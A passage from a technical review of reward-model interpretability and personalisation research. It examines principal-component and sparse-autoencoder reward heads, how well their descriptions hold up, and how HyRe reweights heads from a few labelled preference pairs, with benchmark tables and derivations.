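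| B, C, A | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| C, A, B | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Two reward heads that span the plane, with weights of either sign, can produce all three of these rankings. An embedding with only the first feature can't produce any of them, because it always gives A and C the same score.

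## What the components mean

Principal component analysis produces directions without labels. Luo and colleagues nevertheless describe their heads as interpretable, because different heads perform best on different attributes. To call a head "humour", a developer needs evidence that it ranks funnier responses higher and that its scores don't mainly reflect something else, such as informality.

### The best head for each attribute

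Luo and colleagues scored the top 100 heads on every category of RewardBench and RPR and reported the best result for each category. With Gemma-2B-RM, head_9 had an accuracy of 0.964 on humour, compared with 0.690 for the single-head baseline. It also tied for the best score on user-friendliness. Head_12 led on narrative quality and linguistic creativity, while head_0, the first component, was the most accurate overall.

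Luck inflates these scores because the best head was chosen and scored on the same items. The humour scores are consistent with a test of 84 items, with head_9 getting 81 right and the baseline 58. If 100 heads guessed at random on such a test, the best would typically score about 0.64. The last column gives a stricter comparison, the expected score of the best of 100 heads that each have the baseline's true accuracy and make independent errors.

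| RPR category, Gemma-2B-RM | Items | Single head | Best of 100 components | Expected best of 100 heads as good as the single head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humour | 84 | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.81 |
| User-friendliness | 89 | 0.506 | 0.798 | 0.64 |
| Narrative quality | 80 | 0.662 | 0.825 | 0.79 |
| Linguistic creativity | 104 | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.91 |
| Scientific rigour | 84 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.96 |

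The results on humour and user-friendliness are unlikely to be due to luck. The margin is small on narrative quality, and on the last two categories the best component does no better than luck alone could explain. This comparison is rough because the components' errors aren't independent and many components are probably less accurate than the baseline.

The evidence for a safety component is weaker. Luo and colleagues mention safety as an attribute that one of the vectors might capture, but with Gemma-2B-RM, none of the 100 heads beat the single-head baseline on RewardBench's safety category. Two heads tied for the best score, 0.745, compared with 0.759 for the baseline, and one of them was the general-purpose head_0.

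High-variance components, which have the lower numbers, seem better at separating the responses in these categories. On both reward-model backbones, every head that led a category has a number below 40. If variance were unrelated to these attributes, some of the leaders should have come from the other 60 heads.

It is still unclear what head_9 measures. A head that prefers casual, friendly writing could do well on both humour and user-friendliness without detecting jokes. Head_9's accuracy on the other categories would show how selective it is, but Luo and colleagues report only the best head for each category. Head numbers also don't carry over between backbones. With Llama3-8B-RM, head_7 and head_37 tied for first on humour, and head_10 led on user-friendliness.

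The humour items may also be fairly easy to separate. A mixture of 100 uniform random heads, weighted using five labelled pairs, scored 0.907 on humour, and a mixture of Gaussian ones scored 0.817. A direct test would choose the best of 100 random heads the same way the best component was chosen. Choosing each head on half the items and scoring it on the other half would also remove the effect of selection.

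### Correlations between attributes

Luo and colleagues also used the heads to compare attributes. For each category, they weighted every head by how well it ranked some labelled pairs, then correlated the weights between categories. With Gemma-2B-RM, the weights for narrative quality correlated at about 0.87 with those for both humour and linguistic creativity. The weights for scientific rigour correlated at −0.46 with those for RewardBench's Chat category and at −0.35 with those for narrative quality. Many other correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

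A high correlation means that the same heads rank both sets of pairs well, and computing it doesn't require knowing what the heads measure. Luo and colleagues suggest that some attributes may be redundant and that scientific rigour may conflict with others. The conflict between rigour and narrative quality could also come from how RPR was built. If rigour is often the competing criterion in storytelling pairs, a head that ranks those pairs correctly will tend to get rigour pairs wrong.

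The weights also suggest that some attributes don't have their own head. The weights for Chat were concentrated mainly on the first few heads, but those for Chat Hard and Safety were spread much more evenly across all 100, so no single head is an obvious candidate for a safety head.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine each head by hand, because there were thousands of them, and they call for automated methods. They also warn that a head could capture a harmful preference, since nothing in the method controls what a head means.

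### Why a component can mix two differences

Components can be hard to name even when the differences between responses are simple. Suppose half the pairs differ only in formatting and the other half only in warmth. The embedding represents formatting along $u = (1, 0)$ and warmth along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and every difference has length one. Leaving centring aside, the average products are

$$M = \tfrac12\big(uu^\top + vv^\top\big) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.68 & 0.24 \\ 0.24 & 0.32 \end{pmatrix}.$$

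The principal components point along $u+v$ and $u-v$, with eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2. The first component gives every pair a score gap of size 0.89, whether the pair differs in formatting or warmth, so someone who read the pairs with the largest gaps would see a mixture of the two. Principal components have to be perpendicular, so they can't match both $u$ and $v$.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't have this restriction. It approximates each embedding difference as

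$$z \approx b + \sum_{j} a_j d_j,$$

where the $d_j$ are learned feature directions, $b$ is a constant vector, and most of the activations $a_j$ are zero for any given pair. With one active feature per pair, the only way to reconstruct every difference in the example exactly is to use the directions $u$ and $v$. Each feature then corresponds to one kind of difference. Real responses usually differ in several ways at once, so the separation is less clean.

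### Describing sparse features

Movva and colleagues train a separate autoencoder on each preference dataset. Each autoencoder has 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair of responses. The sign of a feature's activation indicates which response has more of that feature. Larger autoencoders produced more redundant and less interpretable features and barely improved predictions.

To name a feature, Movva and colleagues show GPT-5 five pairs of responses with large activations and ask what most clearly distinguishes the responses. They then test the description on 300 other pairs for which the feature is active. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judges which response, if either, better fits the description. The fidelity score is the correlation between these judgments and the activations. They keep a feature if the correlation is statistically significant after correcting for the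 number of features tested.

This test is fairly easy to pass. With 32 features, the correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0016, and a correlation of roughly 0.18 on 300 pairs is enough to meet it. A description can therefore pass while accounting for only about 3% of the variation in a feature's activation. Movva and colleagues accept that their descriptions are incomplete and recommend reading pairs with a range of activations before relying on a description.

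The last step is the regression on people's choices, which gives results such as these:

- In LMArena, one feature represents Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. It occurs in 45% of pairs and raises a response's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points.
- In data from Reddit, another represents answering with a witty one-liner instead of advice. It occurs in 11% of pairs and raises the win rate by 3 points.

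A named feature can still have opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF. A feature's description also doesn't explain why people prefer or reject it. Community Alignment shows a strong preference against sustainability, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely reason, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

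Several checks support the method. On average, the sparse features achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's gain over chance in predicting choices. Some Community Alignment annotators also explained their choices in writing, and in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that the explanation matched at least one active feature. It found a match in 33.3% of pairs when given the same number of randomly chosen inactive features, so many matches come from descriptions general enough to fit almost anything. In five datasets, 47 features significantly predicted choices. Three outside researchers rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful.

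In the most practical check, Movva and colleagues took the LMArena feature described as refusing requests, reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs where it was strongest, and retrained a reward model. The model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its overall performance held up. Such a large safety gain would have been unlikely if the description had been badly wrong.

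### Principal components compared with sparse features

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether principal components can be named. They had three language models choose the better response in each of 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM. They then extracted 32 features from OpenAI text embeddings in several ways. For each feature, a language model wrote a description based on the five most extreme pairs, and a second model applied it to 100 other pairs with large scores. A feature passed if the second model's judgments were significantly associated with its scores.

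| Method | Features that passed, out of 32 | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AUC, Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principal components of the differences | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder on the differences | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger sparse autoencoder, 32 most predictive features | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Principal components of a supervised network | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
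| Sparse autoencoder on a supervised network | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The principal components and the sparse features predicted the models' choices about equally well, but more than four times as many sparse features as components passed the description test. The components contained useful information, but it was hard to describe one component at a time.

This result may not transfer fully to decomposed reward models, because Wedgwood and colleagues used a general text embedding model, and a reward model's training may make its leading components easier to describe. A meaningful component could also fail the test if its five most extreme pairs suggested a poor description or if it combines several meaningful differences. Still, if only four of 32 components pass such a lenient test, a developer shouldn't assume that a component has a simple name.

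The supervised features, which came from a small neural network trained on the models' judgments, predicted choices much better. Wedgwood and colleagues take this as a sign that the relationship between embedding differences and judgments is strongly nonlinear. But the network also received the prompt's embedding, so some of the improvement may come from information about what the user had asked.

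The AUC figures use all 32 features, including those without a valid description. The 18 described features might predict less well on their own, so 0.61 doesn't measure how much the descriptions explain.

### Starting with the names

Another approach is to choose the names first and then look for directions that match them. In *From Weights to Words*, a language model lists reasons for choosing each of two options, then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. It compares options on each dimension, and a regression finds the direction in embedding space that best predicts the resulting scores.

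For responses by language models, 15 named dimensions such as conciseness, structure and clarity covered only 6.2% of the variance in the embeddings, or 14.4% of what the first 15 principal components covered. The same ratio was 57.8% for ten named dimensions for moral dilemmas and 46.8% for ten for films.

The figure for responses is low partly because of how *From Weights to Words* measures variance. It draws two responses independently from the whole collection, so they may answer different prompts, and much of the difference between them may be in subject matter. The two responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so the named dimensions might account for more of the variation between them.

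The dimensions can predict choices well even if they capture little variance. In experiments with about 450 people each, ten principal components captured about twice as much variance as the ten named dimensions, but the named dimensions predicted individuals' choices better for moral dilemmas and about equally well for films. The researchers didn't run this test on responses by language models.

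### Sparse features inside a reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build sparse features into the reward model itself. They train an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using the hidden state at the last token of each sentence in a large collection of web text. They then discard the later layers, keep the autoencoder's encoder fixed, and train a linear head on its features:

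$$r(x,y) = \sum_j w_j\, a_j(x,y).$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ for one response, rather than for the difference between two responses. The autoencoder has 16 times as many features as the hidden state has coordinates (65,536 for Llama 3 8B), and 192 features are active at a time. A developer can therefore break any reward down into at most 192 contributions. The system is called SARM (Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model).

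GPT-4o described the features based on texts that activated them. "Calculations and programming" has a positive weight, and "harmful actions and advice" has a negative one. Some descriptions seem more coherent than the texts they summarize. The texts for "ethical considerations" include advice about sharing sensitive information, but also a generic invitation to ask more questions. The texts for "derogatory and offensive" include advice on using aliases and keeping a low profile. GPT-4o still reported no clear deviations from either theme.

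Changing a weight provides better evidence. Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and barely changed for other responses, including the rejected ones to the same prompts. The feature therefore does more than detect that a prompt is about safety.

The 4.3-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an 8B Skywork reward model. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one lowered the score to 68.4, so learned features help. But the random version still performed well, even though there was no reason to expect its features to be meaningful, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that the features can be named.

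SARM's features could also drift from what they originally represented, because the encoder stays fixed during reward training while the layers that feed it keep changing. Zhang and colleagues wrote their descriptions after training, which avoids outdated names, but training doesn't ensure that each feature still represents a single idea. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) gives a small example of the problem from a different model, in which one feature responds to mathematical symbols and another responds to words such as "think" and "formula" but also to common function words. The paper calls its interpretation of the second feature "suggestive rather than definitive".

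Sparse features can also help describe an ordinary reward head. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, takes the dot product of the head $w$ with each feature direction $d_j$. Since

$$w\cdot z \approx w\cdot b + \sum_j a_j\,(w\cdot d_j),$$

this gives the amount that each unit of a feature adds to the score gap. A developer could use the same calculation on a principal component, provided the autoencoder was trained on the same embeddings. A component that combined formatting and warmth would then have large values for both features. The description would be incomplete, because the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct the embeddings exactly.

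*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) suggests that formatting deserves attention. The study trained an adapter to adjust the sparse features of two frozen Gemma 2 chat models to fit the preferences in UltraFeedback. With the 2B model, switching off the adapter's adjustments to style features raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off its adjustments to features related to ethics, safety and honesty raised it only to 2.63. The gap was smaller with the 9B model, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 and 2.67 respectively. UltraFeedback is also part of the data behind the decomposed reward models, so a component that predicts its preferences well may be tracking presentation.

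### Do the descriptions match what a head does?

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, argue that methods such as the DRM leave open whether their components mean anything to people. They study reward models trained only on preference pairs, with several linear heads and a router that weights the heads according to the prompt, much as ArmoRM's gate does. They compare ordinary training with a version that encourages the router to use few heads per prompt but all heads about equally often overall, and that also encourages the heads' score gaps to be uncorrelated.

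For each head, they had a language model describe the prompts where that head received the most weight, then measured how well the description predicted the head's weight on 200 other prompts. The average correlation was 0.29 with ordinary training and 0.38 with the extra constraints. On a version of this measure adapted to sparse features, SARM scored 0.09 and Movva and colleagues' method scored 0.21. These comparisons are imperfect because the methods attach descriptions to different things.

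A description such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" shows when the model uses a head, but not what the head rewards. Wang, Mu and colleagues therefore checked whether each head was especially accurate on the prompts where it had the most weight. Heads trained with the extra constraints beat the average head on those prompts by 15.1 percentage points, compared with 0.09 points under ordinary training. Overall accuracy was slightly lower with the constraints, at 83.8% rather than 84.8%.

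They also tested names by changing the weights. They trained ten heads on RPR with the desired attribute written into each prompt, then removed the attribute at test time and increased the weight of the head associated with it. Giving that head all the weight corrected more than 60% of the pairs that the model had ranked wrongly without it. Randomly chosen heads also changed many rankings, though less effectively, so a developer who tries this on a principal component should compare the result with the effect of giving other components the same weight.

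### Names based on concept directions

A developer can also try to name a head by comparing it with directions for known concepts. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in one concept, such as confidence or formatting. The difference between the two sides' average embeddings gives a direction for the concept. The cosine between this direction and a reward head measures how closely they align.

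Naming a head only makes sense if the data determine its direction. Eldagla and colleagues point out that the directions in a jointly learned reward basis can be mixed without changing any prediction, as long as the users' weights change to compensate. Naming one of those directions is therefore meaningless. The data do determine each principal component, up to its sign, unless two eigenvalues are equal. But when eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the data can rotate the components substantially.

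Eldagla and colleagues compared 11 concepts with the shared direction they fitted to choices in Community Alignment. Seven aligned with it more closely than random directions would, but the cosines were only about 0.03 to 0.08 in magnitude. The concepts also overlapped heavily. The directions for safety and values had a cosine of 0.98, so a head that aligned with one would almost inevitably align with the other.

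Given identical prompts, two language models then wrote contrasting texts for six of the concepts. If a concept direction depended only on the concept, the two models' texts should have given nearly the same direction for each concept.

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
| --- | --- |
| Creativity | 0.953 |
| Formatting | 0.930 |
| Diversity | 0.831 |
| Fluency | 0.775 |
| Confidence | 0.758 |
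| Repetition | −0.248 |

Directions computed from the two models' texts had an average cosine of 0.667. Sampling noise doesn't explain the disagreement, because directions computed from two halves of the same model's texts had an average cosine of about 0.95. For repetition, the two models' directions pointed opposite ways, although Eldagla and colleagues inspected the texts and found that both models had written correct examples. A head could therefore seem to reward repetition when compared with one model's direction and to penalise it when compared with the other's. The researchers recommend either reporting which model wrote the texts or averaging the directions from several models before comparing them with a head.

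## Weighting the heads from a few labelled choices

A developer can use a head without knowing what it measures. If a new user labels a few preference pairs, the developer can give more weight to the heads that agree with those choices. Luo and colleagues do this with a rule that Lee and colleagues devised for a different kind of head. The rule needs no training, but details such as whether to sum or average the losses can greatly change the weights.

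### Hypothesis reweighting

Lee and colleagues' method, hypothesis reweighting (HyRe), starts with $K$ heads and an adaptation set of pairs that the user has labelled.

1. Run the model once on the labelled pairs and score every response with every head.
2. Add up each head's losses over the pairs to get $L_i$.
3. Give head $i$ the weight

$$k_i = \frac{e^{-L_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-L_j}} .$$

4. Score new responses with the weighted sum of the heads.

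For preference pairs, the loss is 0-1 error, which is 1 if the head ranks the pair wrongly and 0 otherwise. Each mistake therefore multiplies a head's weight by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. After five pairs, a head with no mistakes has 2.7 times the weight of a head with one mistake and 148 times the weight of a head with five.

The formula is a version of Bayes' rule. Suppose each head is a hypothesis about the user, and all are equally likely at first. If the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, $e^{-L_i}$ is the probability that head $i$ assigns to all the user's choices together, and $k_i$ is the head's posterior probability. Lee and colleagues cite a theorem that extends this to other losses, showing that under a few basic axioms the formula is the only coherent way to update beliefs from a loss. The axioms don't fix the scale of the loss, so they don't determine how much one mistake should lower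 a head's weight.

As the user labels more pairs, the weight concentrates on the heads that fit best, but this doesn't help if no mixture of the heads fits the user. Reweighting did essentially no better than equal weights on four benchmarks, which covered online comments, product reviews, satellite images and wildlife photographs. Lee and colleagues suspect that their heads could not express the behaviour these tasks needed.

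With 40 labels, labelling the pairs on which the weighted heads were least certain gave 89.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 88.8% for random pairs. With ten labels, the difference was only 0.2 points.

### Summed and averaged losses

Luo and colleagues change the rule by using the Bradley-Terry loss instead of 0-1 error and averaging it over the adaptation set instead of summing it.

| Mean loss | Weight, averaged | Weight, summed over 5 pairs | Weight, summed over 15 pairs |
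| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.09 | under 0.01 |

Averaging the loss over $n$ pairs takes the $n$-th root of the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so 15 pairs count for no more than one. Extra pairs make the estimate of each head's mean loss more accurate, but they don't concentrate the weights on fewer heads.

One of Lee and colleagues' ablations helps to show how much this lowers accuracy. They divided the summed loss by a temperature $\tau$ before computing the weights, so setting $\tau$ to the number of pairs gives the average loss. The table shows accuracy on ten RewardBench subsets, where equal weights scored 92.40%.

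| Labelled pairs | Summed ($\tau = 1$) | Averaged ($\tau$ = number of pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 92.73 | 92.73 |
| 2 | 92.90 | 92.73 |
| 5 | 93.12 | 92.85 |
| 10 | 93.44 | 92.70 |

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of pairs when the losses were summed, but hardly changed when they were averaged. Extra labels also barely improved accuracy at a very low temperature, because almost all the weight went to one head. At $\tau = 0.01$, accuracy was 92.88% with one pair and 92.90% with twenty.

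These results are for 0-1 error and for heads trained as an ensemble, so they don't transfer directly to a decomposed reward model (DRM). In a DRM, the negative heads largely remove the problem.

### What the negative heads change

HyRe's weights can't be negative, so a head that ranks all five of a user's pairs wrongly gets a very small weight, even though flipping its sign would rank them all correctly. *LoRe* (2025), which learns its heads from many users' choices, also restricts a new user's weights to non-negative numbers that sum to one.

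A DRM's list contains both $w$ and $-w$ for this reason. How the weight is split between them follows from the identity $\log\sigma(t)-\log\sigma(-t)=t$. Let $\bar z$ be the average embedding difference over the labelled pairs. The mean losses of the two heads then differ by the average score gap:

$$L(-w) - L(w) = w\cdot\bar z .$$

The weight on $w$ is therefore $e^{\,w\cdot\bar z}$ times the weight on $-w$. If $w$ scores the user's chosen responses higher on average, it gets more weight than $-w$, and otherwise it gets less.

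Suppose a DRM has two components, A and B, with average gaps of 0.4 and −0.2 respectively across a user's labelled pairs.

| Head | Mean loss | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| −A | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| −B | 0.65 | 0.27 |

The four weights are nearly equal, but most of the weight on A cancels against the weight on −A. This leaves about 0.10 on A and −0.05 on B, so the user's reward points along 2A − B. Summing the losses over five pairs would give 0.44 on A and −0.20 on B, but rankings depend only on direction, which differs by only about 2.5 degrees. HyRe's own heads don't cancel this way, so nearly equal weights give a score close to the plain average of the heads.

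When the score gaps are small, the effective weight on each component is roughly proportional to $w_j\cdot\bar z$. The user's reward head is then approximately

$$w_{\text{user}} \;\propto\; \sum_{j=1}^{50} (w_j\cdot\bar z)\, w_j .$$

This is the projection of $\bar z$, the average of the user's embedding differences, onto the space spanned by the DRM's 50 components. A heavily regularised Bradley-Terry head, trained on the same few pairs and restricted to the same 50 dimensions, would point in the same direction. With larger gaps the rule departs from this formula, because it limits the weight of components with large gaps, especially if the gaps differ in sign from pair to pair.

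Projecting onto all 2,048 components for Gemma-2B would leave $\bar z$ unchanged, so under this approximation principal components help only by removing part of it. That could still help a lot, because the average of five differences includes a lot of accidental variation in subject and wording. Scoring responses with $\bar z$ itself would be a simple way to measure the benefit, but Luo and colleagues don't include that baseline.

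A developer could instead drop the negative heads and fit weights of either sign by logistic regression. This fits the weights jointly, whereas HyRe scores each head separately. But five pairs can't determine 50 weights, since many different settings fit all five pairs perfectly. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *One Adapts to Any* by starting from weights learned on other users and taking a few gradient steps on the new user's choices, with no restriction on the signs. A single gradient step from zero would change each weight in proportion to $w_j\cdot\bar z$, the same direction that the DRM's rule gives for small gaps. Starting from the learned weights adds what the earlier users had in common.

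Fitting the weights jointly isn't necessarily better when labels are scarce. In a comparison by Lee and colleagues, fitting them by convex optimisation gave 84.5% accuracy with 40 labelled pairs, while HyRe reached 85.7% with five pairs and 87.7% with 40. A plain average of the heads was 83.4% accurate.

### HyRe on RewardBench

Lee and colleagues added 100 heads to each of three public reward models and trained them on UltraFeedback. They then adapted the weights separately to each of the smaller test sets in RewardBench.

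| Backbone | Original model | Equal weights | 1 pair | 5 pairs | 10 pairs | Best possible weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 88.4 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 93.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 97.2 |

The last column comes from fitting the weights to the test data, so it is an upper limit for these heads. Equal weights never beat the original model, so the modest improvement comes from the reweighting and not from having an ensemble. With the second backbone, one labelled pair made the model worse than both the original and the equal-weight version, and five pairs made it only slightly better than the original. On Chat Hard it was still worse than the original with ten pairs, at 74.7 compared with 77.2.

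Lee and colleagues say their method beats the best reward models of the same sizes, but those models don't get any labels. Labels from a subset also show what it tests. In one subset, made up of offensive requests that a model should refuse, the best of the 100 heads ranked every pair correctly and the worst ranked every pair wrongly, so a handful of labels is enough to tell such heads apart. In deployment, a reward model would have no indication that the next prompt came from the same subset.

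With ten labelled pairs, 0-1 error gave higher accuracy than cross-entropy (the Bradley-Terry loss) on all three subsets. The gap was largest on DoNotAnswer, a set of requests that a model should decline, where 0-1 error raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% and cross-entropy raised it only to 62.3%. On the other two subsets, 0-1 error led by two to three points. With only one pair, cross-entropy did better on two of the three subsets, probably because it also uses the size of the score gap, but it barely improved with more pairs.

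Lee and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy having no upper limit. If a head scores the rejected response in one pair 10 points above the chosen one, its loss rises by about 10 and its weight falls by a factor of about 22,000, so its results on the other pairs hardly matter. The DRM also uses cross-entropy, but averaging over five pairs reduces that factor to about 7, and Luo and colleagues normalise the features so that the gaps don't become too large. It is therefore unclear whether 0-1 error would improve a DRM, but this would be easy to test.

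Using more heads improved accuracy, with diminishing returns. With 20 labelled pairs, average accuracy on the ten subsets was 90.9% for 5 heads, 93.0% for 25, 93.4% for 50 and 93.7% for 100. Reweighting rarely concentrated the weight on a single head. Lee and colleagues computed an effective number of heads, $\exp(-\sum_i k_i\log k_i)$, which is 1 if one head has all the weight and 100 if all have equal weight. It averaged 43 across the subsets and ranged from 22, for a set of deliberately misleading answers, to 76, for C++ code.

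Weights adapted to a mix of two tasks did surprisingly well, scoring nearly as high on each task as weights adapted to that task alone. Weights adapted only to a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous gave 72.6% accuracy on a set of maths solutions. Replacing a tenth of that data with maths pairs raised maths accuracy to 98.9%, close to the 99.7% from maths pairs alone, and lowered accuracy on the harmless requests only from 88.3% to 86.6%.

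### The decomposed reward model and random heads

Luo and colleagues gave their methods 15 labelled pairs for each category of RewardBench and five for each category of RPR. The table shows average accuracy across categories. Every method except the single head uses 100 heads and the same weighting rule.

| Heads | RewardBench, Gemma-2B-RM | RewardBench, Llama3-8B-RM | RPR, Gemma-2B-RM | RPR, Llama3-8B-RM |
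| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single head | 0.733 | 0.871 | 0.714 | 0.844 |
| Shared-base ensemble | 0.740 | 0.873 | 0.721 | 0.832 |
| Random, uniform | 0.787 | 0.857 | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| Random, Gaussian | 0.786 | 0.868 | 0.771 | 0.875 |
| DRM | 0.814 | 0.885 | 0.900 | 0.931 |

The DRM has the highest average in every column. (The single-head figures for Llama3-8B-RM differ by about a point from the 0.862 and 0.853 that Luo and colleagues report when they compare it with individual components.)

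Random heads produce much of the improvement without principal components. On RPR with Gemma-2B-RM, uniform random heads achieve about 72% of the DRM's gain over the single head. With Llama3-8B-RM, Gaussian random heads achieve about 36%. The single head is a weak baseline here, since a developer with five labelled pairs and a set of random heads can often beat it.

Those percentages are quite uncertain, because they use whichever kind of random head did better. The two kinds should perform about equally well, but on RPR, uniform heads are ahead by nearly 8 points with one backbone and behind by 5 with the other. If the two kinds are averaged, random heads provide about half of the gain with Gemma-2B-RM and only 6% with Llama3-8B-RM. The reported standard deviations don't capture this uncertainty, because they measure variation between adaptation sets, not between draws of the heads. Redrawing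 the random heads a few dozen times would measure that variation and take very little compute.

The comparison may also disadvantage the random heads, because Luo and colleagues mention adding negatives only for the DRM. If the random lists had no negatives, nearly equal weights would leave the sum of 100 arbitrary heads in every score. That sum is unrelated to the user and changes with every draw, which would explain why the two kinds of random head give such different results. A better control would use 50 random directions and their negatives.

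On RewardBench with Gemma-2B-RM, random heads provide about two-thirds of the DRM's gain, and uniform random heads score higher than the DRM on Safety (0.800 versus 0.783). The DRM improves most over the single head on Chat Hard (from 0.467 to 0.650) and Reasoning (from 0.759 to 0.872). With Llama3-8B-RM, the overall gain is only 1.4 points and comes entirely from Chat Hard, which rises from 0.684 to 0.755, while the other three categories fall slightly.

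The shared-base ensemble is the table's closest match to the original HyRe, but it seems to have failed as an ensemble. Its standard deviation over 20 adaptation sets is 0.000 in every category, so the choice of pairs made no difference. Either the heads had become nearly identical, as Luo and colleagues suggest, or the averaged losses left the weights almost equal. Lee and colleagues improved results with ensembles of this kind, using summed 0-1 error and large fixed random parts to keep the heads different. The table therefore doesn't show that principal components are better than a well-tuned ensemble.

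The weighted combination often does better than any single component. With Gemma-2B-RM, it beats the best of the top 100 components on every RPR category except user-friendliness, even though Luo and colleagues picked that component using the test results. On linguistic creativity, the combination scores 0.953 and the best component 0.885. With Llama3-8B-RM, the combination does better on three of the five categories. This makes sense if the rule builds a new direction for each category instead of searching for a component that already matches it.

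### How many labels and heads

The accuracy a user gets depends on which pairs they label. For the DRM on RPR, the standard deviation of the overall average is under 0.02, but individual categories vary more. Accuracy on user-friendliness with Gemma-2B-RM is 0.789 with a standard deviation of 0.062, so one set of five pairs could easily give 0.73 and another 0.85.

In an ablation with the same backbone, Luo and colleagues found that larger adaptation sets improved accuracy, though accuracy on RewardBench rose little beyond 15 pairs. Adding heads also helped, up to about 100. With only three pairs, results were unstable, and using fewer heads sometimes worked better.

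The trouble with three pairs is probably that some heads match the labels by chance. A head that guesses at random ranks all three pairs correctly one time in eight, so 12 or 13 out of 100 such heads would get a perfect score. With five pairs, about three would, and with 15, almost none. A shorter list of heads also contains fewer that can score well by chance.

### The same rule with better heads

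Shen and colleagues tested HyRe with two sets of heads on a frozen 3B reward model, using 16 labelled pairs per attribute. One set was a shared-base ensemble, and the other came from their own hidden-group method. They trained both sets on the same pairs from HelpSteer2 and RPR.

| Method | RPR, nine attributes | HelpSteer2, five attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single head | 0.659 | 0.763 |
| Shared-base ensemble, reweighted | 0.682 | 0.733 |
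| Hidden-group heads, reweighted | 0.897 | 0.788 |

On RPR, the same reweighting rule is 21 points more accurate with the hidden-group heads. On HelpSteer2, reweighting the ensemble does worse than not adapting. The heads evidently matter far more than the rule in this comparison. Shen and colleagues didn't include principal components, so how a DRM would rank in the table is unclear.

They also point out that HyRe requires every new user to label examples. They instead train a small network, or router, to choose the weights from the prompt and a written description of what the user wants. It learns from 50 examples per attribute, with targets set by the same $e^{-\text{loss}}$ update, which is called the Hedge algorithm when used to combine advice from several experts. The router scored 0.822 on RPR and 0.783 on HelpSteer2 without any labelled pairs from the test set. That is well below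 reweighting on RPR but about equal to it on HelpSteer2, and a user can write one sentence instead of comparing 16 pairs of responses.

### What the tests measure

In the DRM experiments, each "user" is a category of a benchmark. The labelled pairs come from the benchmark's test data, so they match the test items in style, source and labelling method. Luo and colleagues don't say whether they removed these pairs before measuring accuracy. If they didn't, the effect on RPR accuracy would be about one point, since five pairs are roughly 6% of a category.

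The labels are also cleaner than a real person's would be, since people sometimes choose carelessly or want different things on different days. With so few labels, one mistake has a large effect. If five embedding differences agree closely and the user mislabels one pair, the average difference shrinks by 40%, and that pair's accidental features enter the average with the wrong sign.

A real person's preferences also don't divide neatly into humour, rigour and user-friendliness. Someone might want humour in emails but none in medical advice. A single set of weights can't express that unless the embedding already combines topic with tone. Lee and colleagues also used ten synthetic personas and explanations written for five levels of education, which are closer to individual users but still simulated. By contrast, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports learning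 preferences from 15 choices by each of 28 volunteers.

### Adapting without a fixed list of heads

Newer methods let a network learn how to turn a user's choices into a reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* does this with a transformer that receives labelled examples as input and predicts the user's next choice without changing its parameters. In the simplified version that the paper analyses, the predicted probability that the user prefers the first response in a new pair is

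$$\sigma\big(\bar z^{\top} U\, z_{\text{new}}\big),$$

where $\bar z$ is again the average difference over the user's labelled pairs, $z_{\text{new}}$ is the embedding difference for the new pair, and $U$ is a matrix learned from earlier users. The DRM's approximate rule has the same form, with the projection onto 50 components in place of $U$.

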